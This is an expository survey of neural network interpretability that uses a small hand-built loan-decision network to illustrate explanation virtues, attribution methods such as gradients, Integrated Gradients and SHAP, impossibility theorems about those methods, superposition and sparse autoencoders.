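# Explaining neural networks: how far research has come and whether there is a theoretical limit

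## What it means to explain a neural network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small calculations joined together. These networks recognise faces, translate languages, predict the shapes of proteins and produce the answers of chatbots. Engineers choose a network's general layout and a training procedure, and the procedure sets the millions or billions of numbers that the network's behaviour depends on. Engineers do not write down the steps the network follows. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, explains, people specify how these models learn but not what they learn.

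An explanation of a neural network is a description of the network, or of part of its behaviour, meant to let a reader understand or predict it. Nothing about the network is hidden. Anyone who has the file can print every number in it, run it on any input and change any value partway through. The vision researcher Thomas Fel, interviewed in Harvard's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*, prefers "glass box" to the usual "black box" because all the numbers are visible but nobody yet knows what they mean. Researchers know all the parts of a network but do not understand the whole. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares their position to that of a physicist who knows every particle and force perfectly and can move each atom at will.

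### Neurons, weights and training

The basic unit is the neuron, which only loosely resembles a brain cell. It multiplies each of several input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed activation function. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron's output for a given input is called its activation. Neurons are usually arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. In a network that processes images, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, early layers might detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

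A neural network's architecture consists of the number of neurons, their arrangement and the activation function. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) explains that an architecture defines a family of functions that differ in their weights and biases, and that training selects one of them. Training begins with an initial set of weights. The network processes examples, and a formula called the loss measures how far its outputs are from the correct ones. The usual method, gradient descent, calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats the process many times. The loss normally depends only on the outputs, so nothing in training favours weights that a person could interpret.

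Most large language models are transformers, an architecture that handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original list and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's. Layers of ordinary neurons sit between the attention layers and work on each token separately. A last step converts the stream into a score for every possible next token. A layer of neurons typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries, which is one reason to expect superposition, in which a network represents more things than it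 has neurons by letting their patterns overlap.

### A network small enough to explain in full

Consider a network with three inputs, x1, x2 and x3, each of them 0 or 1. It computes

h = ReLU(x2 + x3) − ReLU(x2 + x3 − 1)

output = ReLU(x1 + h − 1)

Suppose a lender uses the network to decide on loans. x1 means that the applicant has an income, x2 that they own a house, and x3 that they have a guarantor. An output of 1 means that they get the loan. The network has three neurons, one for each ReLU, and ten numbers to set: seven weights and three biases. The quantity h is the difference between the outputs of the two first-layer neurons, not a neuron itself. The output neuron receives h and x1.

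| x1 | x2 | x3 | ReLU(x2+x3) | ReLU(x2+x3−1) | h | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first neuron counts how many of x2 and x3 are on. The second is 1 only when both are on, and subtracting it then reduces the count from 2 to 1. So h is 1 whenever at least one of them is on, which is the logical "x2 or x3". The output neuron adds x1 to h and subtracts 1, and the result is positive only if x1 and h are both 1. The network therefore computes "x1 and (x2 or x3)", which means an income and either a house or a guarantor.

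The rule fully explains this network. It gives the right output for all eight inputs, its inner clause corresponds to a value inside the network, and the neurons that produce that value have simple functions. The rule applies only when the inputs are 0 or 1, though the network also returns a number for other inputs, such as 0.5.

### What there is to explain

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) points out that researchers rarely specify what they want from an interpretation, which often leaves it unclear what would count as a valid one. A rejected applicant wants to know why the network's answer was 0 in their case. Attribution scores address this kind of question about a single output by giving each input a number for its share in the result. An engineer may care about an internal part, such as the neuron that is active only when x2 and x3 are both on. A regulator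 is more likely to want the behaviour over all inputs, which for the lender's network is the whole rule.

One may also ask how training produced the network. This question doesn't arise for the lender's network, since a person picked its ten numbers by hand. For trained networks, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that people understand the code far better than the network it produces. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Stein and Raidl find the learning process itself opaque, even to designers with full access to it, because of three properties: small differences in the starting weights can grow into large ones, each update feeds back into the next, and the course of learning depends on the particular training data. Removing these properties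 would change how networks learn, so they think some of the opacity may be irreducible. The two positions are compatible, because one can know an update rule perfectly and still have little idea where a million applications of it will lead. Even if the opacity of learning is irreducible, that would not show that the finished network can't be explained, since a person can work out the lender's rule without knowing where the weights came from.

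Researchers use the field's two main names, explainability and interpretability, inconsistently, so neither word shows which kind of explanation they mean. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 specialists from industry and universities. Seven of them treated the two words as interchangeable. Ten tied explainability to accounts of a model's outputs, regardless of what happens inside it, and ten tied interpretability to understanding the model's internals. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) uses a different definition, calling a model interpretable if its structure makes it obvious how it works, as with a small decision tree. The narrower term "mechanistic interpretability" is somewhat better defined. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*,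 reserve it for work on how a model solves a general class of problems, as opposed to why it made one particular decision.

### Four virtues that can come apart

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network actually computes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires their intermediate steps to match. The rule "(x1 and x2) or (x1 and x3)" is logically equivalent to the rule above, so it is right on all eight inputs. But it describes a different procedure, one that needs a value for "x1 and x2". The network contains no such value, since x1 never reaches the first-layer neurons. Forcing h to 1 for an applicant who has an income and nothing else changes the network's output from 0 to 1. The original rule predicts this change,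 but the rewritten rule makes no prediction because it doesn't include h.

Coverage is the share of a network's behaviour or parts that an explanation accounts for. "Without an income, no loan" is true because of how the network computes: when x1 is 0, the sum x1 + h − 1 cannot rise above zero. This explanation covers four of the eight inputs and doesn't determine the output for the other four. "The output equals x1" is right on seven of the eight inputs and fails only for the applicant with an income but neither house nor guarantor. A tester whose sample lacked that applicant would never notice the error, but the explanation is wrong as an account of the computation because it leaves out two inputs that the network uses. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats faithfulness as non-negotiable and coverage as a statistical question of whether the explanation still holds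 outside the few examples on which researchers found it.

The simplicity of an explanation depends on how much a reader has to take in. The eight-row table above reproduces the network's outputs without error, but for a network with thirty such inputs, such a table would have more than a billion rows. A record of every multiplication and addition has the same problem. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls this record the straightforward explanation. It exists for any network on any input and amounts to a proof that the network gives the output it gives, but it compresses nothing and predicts nothing new. No one could read such a record for a modern language model, which has millions of neurons and trillions of connections according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. Simplicity can be measured by the number of things an explanation mentions, the number of bits needed to write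 it down, or the length of the shortest program that generates it (its Kolmogorov complexity), and these measures may rank the same explanations differently.

The usefulness of an explanation depends on who needs it. "You need an income" helps an applicant who owns a house but has no income, because getting one would change the decision. It doesn't help a regulator who wants to know whether guarantors ever matter. Even the unfaithful rule "the output equals x1" might be enough for a lender who wants a rough forecast of approvals. Sharkey and colleagues make usefulness part of understanding, which they define as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Of the 15 specialists whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed, 11 said the explanation methods they used were insufficient for their purposes.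 The sample was small and everyone in it relied on attribution methods, so the result is little evidence about other kinds of explanation.

### Three senses of "limit"

A full record of a neural network's arithmetic always exists, so the claim that neural networks cannot be explained is false if it means that no explanation of any kind exists. The claim becomes serious once someone specifies which properties the explanation must have. For example, no explanation of the lender's network can be right about every possible applicant while mentioning only two of the three inputs. For each input, there are two applicants who differ only in that input and get different answers, so a rule that ignores it must be wrong about one of them. This is a principled limit, meaning a bound that follows from mathematics or logic under stated assumptions. It no longer applies if the explanation may mention the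 third input or make one error in eight. The serious limit theorems about attribution and description length also need to be read with attention to their assumptions.

A second possibility is that a good explanation exists but nobody can find or check it in a feasible amount of time. Checking the lender's rule takes eight runs. With a hundred inputs of the same kind, there would be about 10^30 combinations, and a computer testing a billion per second would need some 40 trillion years. Inspecting the weights sometimes makes the trials unnecessary, as it did for h, but this is not guaranteed to work. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that finding circuits, the sets of parts that jointly carry out a computation, is computationally hard, and that search programs typically find only approximate answers. They also hold that no feasible general method will find explanations that are optimal for all models,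 all data and all purposes. That seems right, but it doesn't rule out methods that work well on the networks people train and for the purposes they have.

Finally, an explanation might exist, and a machine might even produce it, but no human could understand it. The interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) quotes a researcher at a leading AI company who imagines a system that tries its best to explain its feats and fails, much as a ten-year-old would fail to grasp how a language model works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call ideas "alien concepts" if they matter to a network's computation but cannot be translated into anything humans could understand. They conjecture that such concepts are few or absent, but acknowledge that they offer no argument for this. A limit of this kind may move as tools improve, because a person with time, good notation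 and software can follow things that the same person could not hold in mind unaided. In 2019, Lillicrap and Kording distinguished two possibilities. A network trained on a complex task might be impossible to understand at all, in which case one should look for a proof of this, or it might be impossible only for humans to understand.

Whether explanation has a theoretical limit depends on how much faithfulness, coverage and simplicity one demands at once, and the answer can differ between a single output and the network's behaviour over all inputs. For each shortfall of present methods, researchers need to find out whether a theorem makes it unavoidable and under what assumptions, whether better tools or more computing power would remove it, or whether a more modest goal would have been enough.

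## Scoring the inputs behind a single prediction

Methods that produce attribution scores are called feature attribution methods. A feature is an input variable, usually a pixel in an image, a token in a text or a column in a table. For the lender's network, the scores divide a decision among the applicant's income, house and guarantor. Several theorems published since 2022 establish limits on what anyone can learn from such scores, so attribution is a good first case for asking whether the shortcomings of explanations have mathematical causes.

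### Gradients

The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used gradients to make saliency maps for image classifiers. A pixel in a saliency map is bright if a small change to that pixel in the original image would change the class score a lot.

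The applicant (1, 1, 1) has an income, a house and a guarantor. If x1 falls by 0.1, the output also falls by 0.1, so the gradient for income is 1. If x2 falls by 0.1, both first-layer neurons fall by 0.1, so their difference h stays at 1 and the output does not change. The same holds for x3. The scores are therefore 1, 0 and 0. They are correct about small changes, but a reader might conclude that the house and the guarantor are irrelevant, even though an applicant who lost both would lose the loan.

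### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, takes larger changes into account. It compares the input with a baseline, such as an all-black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line between the two. If x is the input and b the baseline, the score of input j is

IG_j = (x_j − b_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (b + α(x − b)) dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Programs approximate the integral with a sum, typically of 20 to 300 steps according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026).

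For the applicant (1, 1, 1) and a baseline of zeros, the line consists of the points (α, α, α). Until α reaches 1/3, the output and all three gradients stay at 0. Between 1/3 and 1/2, all three gradients are 1. Beyond 1/2, the sum x2 + x3 is greater than 1, so h no longer changes and only income still has a gradient of 1. Averaging the gradients over the whole line gives income a score of 2/3, and the house and the guarantor 1/6 each.

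### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. Applied to a network, the method starts from the baseline, switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and credits each input with the change in output at its turn. Since the credit depends on the order, the method averages over all orders. Three inputs have six:

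| Order of switching on | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 | Credit to x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x3, x2, x1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The general formula groups together the orders that give the same credit:

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

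The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out j. Here p is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have their actual values. The fraction is the share of orderings of the p inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before j.

A network cannot run with an input missing. SHAP, the widely used version of Shapley values introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), replaces missing inputs with values from a dataset and averages the results. Most programs draw these values without regard to the inputs that remain, so they may feed the network combinations that never occur in reality. The number of possible sets of inputs also doubles with each extra input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that exact Shapley values are NP-hard to compute in general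 (at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast solution), so programs usually estimate them.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree on this applicant, but they can differ. For the function x1 · x2² at (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2, while Integrated Gradients gives 1/3 and 2/3. Both methods depend on the baseline. If the baseline is someone with only an income, the applicant (1, 1, 1) gets 0 for income and 1/2 each for the house and the guarantor. That is reasonable, since both people have an income, but a reader who doesn't know the baseline could easily misread the scores.

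### Completeness and linearity

Both methods have two properties that matter for the theorems. Completeness means the scores add up to the output for this input minus the average output over the baseline. In the example, 2/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1 − 0. Linearity, in the sense used here, means if the output is a sum of functions that each take one input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

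Such properties appeal to researchers because a list of them can single out one method. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one member of their class of additive scores has certain desirable properties. After other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims that Integrated Gradients was unique, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) showed in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that several other lists single it out. These results don't conflict, because each assumes a different list, but they don't establish which list a user should want.

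The properties also don't guarantee that a reader can recover how the network works. The formula (4x1 + x2 + x3)/6 gets the same scores as the lender's network at (1, 1, 1), which are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Losing the house would lower the formula's output from 1 to 5/6, but it wouldn't change the network's output, because the guarantor is enough. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* acknowledges in its conclusion that the method does not address interactions between inputs or the logic the network uses.

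### What complete and linear scores cannot settle

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a theorem about this weakness in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024). They consider a user who wants to know how the output would respond if one input changed within some range around its present value, such as whether a higher income would raise or lower the predicted chance of repayment. The user sees only the scores and has to choose between two descriptions, say "rises" and "falls".

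Two probabilities measure how well the user's rule for choosing works. One is the probability of a correct answer for the least favourable model that rises, and the other is the same probability for the least favourable model that falls. A coin toss gives 0.5 and 0.5, and always answering "rises" gives 1 and 0. In both cases the sum is 1, and the user has learned nothing from the model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the sum cannot exceed 1 with any complete and linear method and any rule for reading its scores, which is what they mean by no better than random guessing.

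The proof makes two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary continuously around its present value and that some of the baseline lies outside the range the user asks about. A similar proof would work for inputs with more than a few separate values, but neither proof covers the on/off inputs of the lender's network. The second is that the class of possible models contains functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and follow straight lines elsewhere. ReLU networks satisfy this once they are moderately large.

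A network with a single input t shows why the theorem holds. Let the baseline be spread evenly from −1 to 1, and suppose the user asks about t = 0. Completeness requires the score to be f(0) minus the average of f over the interval. Suppose one model equals t up to t = 0.2 and then continues with slope −5.25. Its value at 0 is 0 and its average is −1, so its score is 1. Another model equals −t up to 0.2 and then continues with slope −7.25. Its average is also −1, so it gets the same score, even though its output falls near zero while the first model's rises. Changing only the first model's slope beyond 0.2 to 1 makes its score 0, and changing it to 7.25 makes the score −1. With several inputs, linearity allows the same construction for any one of them.

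The plain gradient distinguishes these two models, since it is 1 for one and −1 for the other. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients reliably detect whether a model is sensitive to an input if the range is small enough, while complete and linear methods can fail at this task. But the gradient at 0 doesn't show the bend at 0.2.

Given the theorem, a score of zero doesn't generally show that an input has no effect, and a positive score doesn't generally mean that raising the input would raise the output. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study in which researchers analyzed clinical trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment.

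The theorem concerns the least favourable models, so scores might be more reliable for the networks that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for a very simple family of functions, axⁿ − x with a random coefficient a, the sign of the score at x = 1 is wrong for more than a quarter of the functions, under mild conditions on the baseline. They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets to test whether scores could be used to tell if raising an input would help and if the output was sensitive to it. For each dataset they trained ten networks, computed scores for 20 examples, and found the true answers by running the network on copies of each example with one input shifted by up to 10 per cent of its range.

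SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, three other methods sometimes did much better: gradients, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and LIME, which fits a linear formula to the network's outputs near that input. On images, all the methods were near chance, but this result deserves some caution because the experiments treated each pixel as a separate feature, while people tend to read saliency maps by region.

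They propose stating the question exactly and then running the network on inputs chosen to answer it. For example, to learn whether the output ever changes by more than 1 per cent when one input changes by up to 5 per cent, a user can try random values in that range. If the output can't change faster than the input, five trials are enough to detect such sensitivity with a probability above 90 per cent, by their formula. Ten inputs that may change together require roughly 20,000 trials. The number of trials grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method is practical for narrow questions but infeasible for a whole photograph.

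A rejected applicant often wants to know what would get the loan approved. An applicant with an income but no house or guarantor has the input (1, 0, 0). Against a baseline of zeros, all three Shapley values are 0, because changing the inputs from the baseline to the applicant's values never changes the output. Running the model again with x3 set to 1 shows that a guarantor would secure the loan.

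### When an explanation carries information

Although gradients succeed over very small ranges, completeness and linearity may not be the only properties that cause explanations to fail. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider set of methods by examining whether an explanation gives its reader any information about the function beyond the prediction itself. It studies local post-hoc explanations, which are computed after training and explain a single output.

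In their definition, the reader's background knowledge is a class of functions that the network might be. Learning the output for one input removes the functions that would give a different output. The explanation then removes those that would have received a different explanation. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if the remaining set of functions is strictly less complex than before. They measure a set's complexity by its Rademacher complexity, which is how well its functions can fit labels assigned by coin tosses.

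If the reader knows that a function is linear, the gradient and one output determine the whole function. A decision tree divides the inputs into boxes and gives the same answer throughout each box, so its gradient is 0 almost everywhere. Learning that the gradient is 0 at an input rules out only the trees with a boundary exactly there, and the remaining trees can fit random labels as well as before. An explanation that only repeats the output is perfectly faithful, but it doesn't rule out any more functions.

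Günther and colleagues apply the test to gradients, SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals. An anchor is a rule that defines a region where most inputs get the same answer as the input being explained. A counterfactual is another input that gets a different answer.

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions with bounded outputs | the gradient is bounded and changes slowly |
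| SHAP values | decision trees of unlimited depth | the depth has a known limit |
| Anchor with exceptions | decision trees of unlimited depth | the depth has a known limit, or the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual with no guarantee of being nearest | continuous functions; decision trees of unlimited depth | the depth has a known limit, or the output changes at a limited rate and the explanation includes its value |

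The proofs change the function in places that don't affect the explanation. A gradient depends only on an arbitrarily small neighbourhood, so one can bend the function to have the required gradient there without constraining it elsewhere. This works even for functions that stay very close to a straight line, because tiny ripples can be steep. SHAP values draw on much more of the input space, which makes their failure more surprising. Apart from the overall average, they depend only on inputs that share at least one value with the input being explained. A deep enough tree can fit any sample of points that share no value with that input, using boxes small enough to exclude every input that does.

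These results are narrower than the paper's title suggests. An anchor without exceptions and a counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest are both informative, even for trees of unlimited depth, because they show that the answer stays the same throughout a region. In practice, ordinary programs search for a nearby counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the nearest. Reporting how quickly the explanation varies around the input also adds information. A gradient with a guarantee about how quickly it varies is informative for functions with bounded gradients, even though a gradient alone is not.

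The definition also counts any reduction in complexity as informative, however slight, so the positive results don't show that a reader learns anything useful. The negative results depend on the reader knowing very little to begin with. A trained network is not an arbitrary differentiable function, and Günther and colleagues point out that accurate image classifiers with low curvature exist. They still seem right to conclude that a developer who provides a score without saying anything about the model's smoothness or simplicity gives the recipient very little to rely on. They doubt that such explanations could satisfy Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

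### Checking explanations from outside

A recipient may also suspect that the explanations are false. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, NeurIPS 2024) considers applicants who pool their decisions and explanations to check a company they don't trust. Each explanation consists of a region around one case and a simple rule that is supposed to reproduce the network's decisions there. The applicants want to know how often the rules are seriously wrong, but they cannot see the network.

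To test a rule, auditors need other cases that fall inside its region. If the smallest region contains a fraction λ of all cases, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed grows roughly as 1/λ, and that some auditing method succeeds with about that many. This would be manageable for regions that hold one case in a hundred, but regions can be far smaller when there are many inputs. In an artificial example with data on three nested spheres in d dimensions, any linear rule for a point on the outer sphere either errs on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data. With 30 inputs, that is about one case in 69 trillion.

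The lower bound is again a worst case over classifiers and explanations, and the framework leaves out SHAP, which doesn't come with a region of this kind. The obstacle also comes partly from limited access to the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg suggest a third-party auditor with the right to examine the model, who could test a rule on freshly made inputs instead of waiting for suitable applicants.

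### Sanity checks and disagreement

Practical doubts about attribution predate these theorems. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, and separately trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. A map that stays the same in either case cannot be explaining what the network learned. Some methods produced maps that depended on neither the model nor the training data and resembled the output of a simple edge detector. Only two of the methods fully passed, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), and many gave a sensible-looking outline of the digit 0 for a network that could do no better than guess.

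More recent results on these checks vary with the network and the data. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, SmoothGrad maps kept a correlation of 0.75 with the originals after the final classifying layer was randomised, compared with 0.39 for Grad-CAM, which builds a coarser map from a late layer of the network. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) had counted SmoothGrad as passing in the 2018 experiments. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) found that Integrated Gradients did fairly well on a weather model, despite its poor record in earlier tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparison with a randomised network as a routine statistical test for all interpretability methods, but calls it a low bar. Passing shows that a map depends on the weights, but the map may still be unfaithful.

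Different methods often rank the inputs of the same prediction differently. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84 per cent of participants said they met this problem in their daily work. It arises partly because the methods compute different quantities, as the gradient and the Shapley values of the applicant (1, 1, 1) do. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to how a method replaces missing inputs and treats interactions, and searches for regions of the data where the choice makes no difference. Changing the settings of a single method can also change its results. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) describes earlier work in which the size of the grey square used to cover parts of an image affected the resulting map.

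Retraining a network can also change the scores. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that read electrocardiograms, found a correlation of only 0.52 between the maps of equally good models that differed in their random starting point. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, one model may rely on the first and another on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that in such cases no ranking of the inputs can be faithful to each model, stable across the models and free of ties. One remedy it proposes is to average over many models. The average describes what the data support, but it doesn't explain the particular network that made the decision.

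*Explainable AI needs formalization* criticizes SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and plain gradients for giving credit to inputs with no statistical link to the target. This criticism is similarly ambiguous, because users can read a score as describing either the network or the data. Suppose that a thermometer reads the temperature plus an error and a second sensor records only the error. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first. The second reading is unrelated to the temperature, but the model uses it, so a score of zero would be unfaithful to the network. The credit is a mistake only if the user takes it to mean that the second reading is itself related to the temperature.

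For language models, attribution methods usually score the tokens of the prompt. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tested several methods on Llama-3.1-8B by removing tokens and observing the effect. On one dataset, Integrated Gradients scored about 62 and plain gradients about −3 on the same measure of faithfulness. When the sentiment of a film review was spread over many words, every method except the paper's own did much worse. A model's answer may also depend on text it has just written. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) follows influence from the prompt through the generated text, which improved the scores of all five underlying methods in all 40 comparisons, by 11 per cent on average. However, such gains depend on the test. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) shows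 that a method can score better on a common type of test just because the altered prompt keeps more of the original information.

### How far the theorems reach

The theorems set theoretical limits that better programming cannot remove while their assumptions hold, but several of those assumptions can be changed. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that completeness is too restrictive and builds scores from simple functions without requiring it. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues therefore doesn't apply to the method, but that alone doesn't make the scores reliable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) changes the network. It treats an attribution as faithful only if the scores predict what happens when someone masks a token or alters an internal value, and it trains the model on such altered states so that the predictions can hold.

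These theorems about attribution apply to a reader who receives a few numbers about one input and knows little else about the function. They don't limit explanation in general, and they leave open whether a faithful explanation of any form must be long. Someone who has the weights can learn more. In the lender's network, a person can recover the exact rule by reading what each of the three neurons computes, even though the same neurons yield the ambiguous scores 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

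## Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The lender's network can be read neuron by neuron because each neuron has one simple function, but neurons in language models often have several. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A neuron in one image classifier responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and a reader learns little from knowing that one is active. Some researchers argued in 2026 that neurons are readable, but by then much of the field had moved to a different unit of analysis.

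That unit is the feature, which here means a property that the network represents internally, such as whether a text is about San Francisco. In attribution research, the same word means an input variable. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats each feature as a direction in activation space, which is a fixed pattern of values across the neurons of a layer. The layer's activation is then the sum of the patterns of all the features present, each multiplied by its strength. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have neurons by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. If so, some neurons must belong to the patterns of several features, which would make them polysemantic.

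### Three features in a plane

Suppose a network has to store three features in only two numbers. Two perpendicular directions leave no room for a third, but three directions can share the plane at angles of 120 degrees:

v1 = (1, 0), v2 = (−1/2, √3/2), v3 = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and it is −1/2 for any two of these vectors. A later neuron reads a feature's strength by taking the inner product of the activation with that feature's direction and applying ReLU.

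| Features present | Activation | Inner products with v1, v2, v3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at strength 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 at strength 1 | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 1 at strength 1, 2 at strength 1/2 | (3/4, √3/4) | 3/4, 0, −3/4 | 3/4, 0, 0 |
| all three at strength 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that occurs alone is recovered exactly, because the two false readings are negative and ReLU removes them. Two equally strong features are recovered at half strength, and a weaker one can vanish. Three equally strong features cancel out, leaving the same activation as when none is present. The arrangement is therefore useful only if the features rarely occur together. If each is present 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a feature that is present occurs with at least one of the others in about 2 per cent of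 cases. This rises to 75 per cent if each is present half the time.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it, with a ReLU at the end. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important features, in perpendicular directions, when features were usually present. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four of them as two opposite pairs, and at 90 per cent it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Without the ReLU, storing more features than dimensions never helps, because negative overlaps then cause errors too. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

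Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, so they are not proof of it. Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent superposition by training networks with extremely sparse activations, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example in which a network has a single on/off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, that each predict a different next token. If the neuron is active only for A, the network gets A right and guesses among three tokens for B, C and D, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is active for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

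### Room in high dimensions

In n dimensions, at most n directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Suppose each of a vector's n entries is set by a coin toss to +1/√n or −1/√n. The inner product of two such vectors is the average of n independent values of +1 or −1, which is close to 0 when n is large. The chance that it is further than ε from 0 is at most 2·exp(−nε²/2). N vectors form fewer than N²/2 pairs, so if N is at most exp(nε²/4), the chance that any pair's inner product is further than ε from 0 is less than 1. A set of N vectors with no such pair must therefore exist. For 10,000 dimensions and ε = 0.1, this gives e^25, or about 70 billion directions, any two of which are within six degrees of perpendicular.

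Far fewer features can be active at once, because each active feature slightly disturbs the reading of every other. With 100 others at full strength in 10,000 dimensions, the disturbances typically add up to about a tenth of the signal, and with 10,000 others they are as large as the signal.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the hypothesis is right, the feature directions exist but nobody knows what they are. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on recorded activations to find them. For an activation x, the encoder calculates a value for every entry i in a large dictionary:

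f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a sum of the entries' directions d_i, plus a constant b:

x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x) ‖d_i‖

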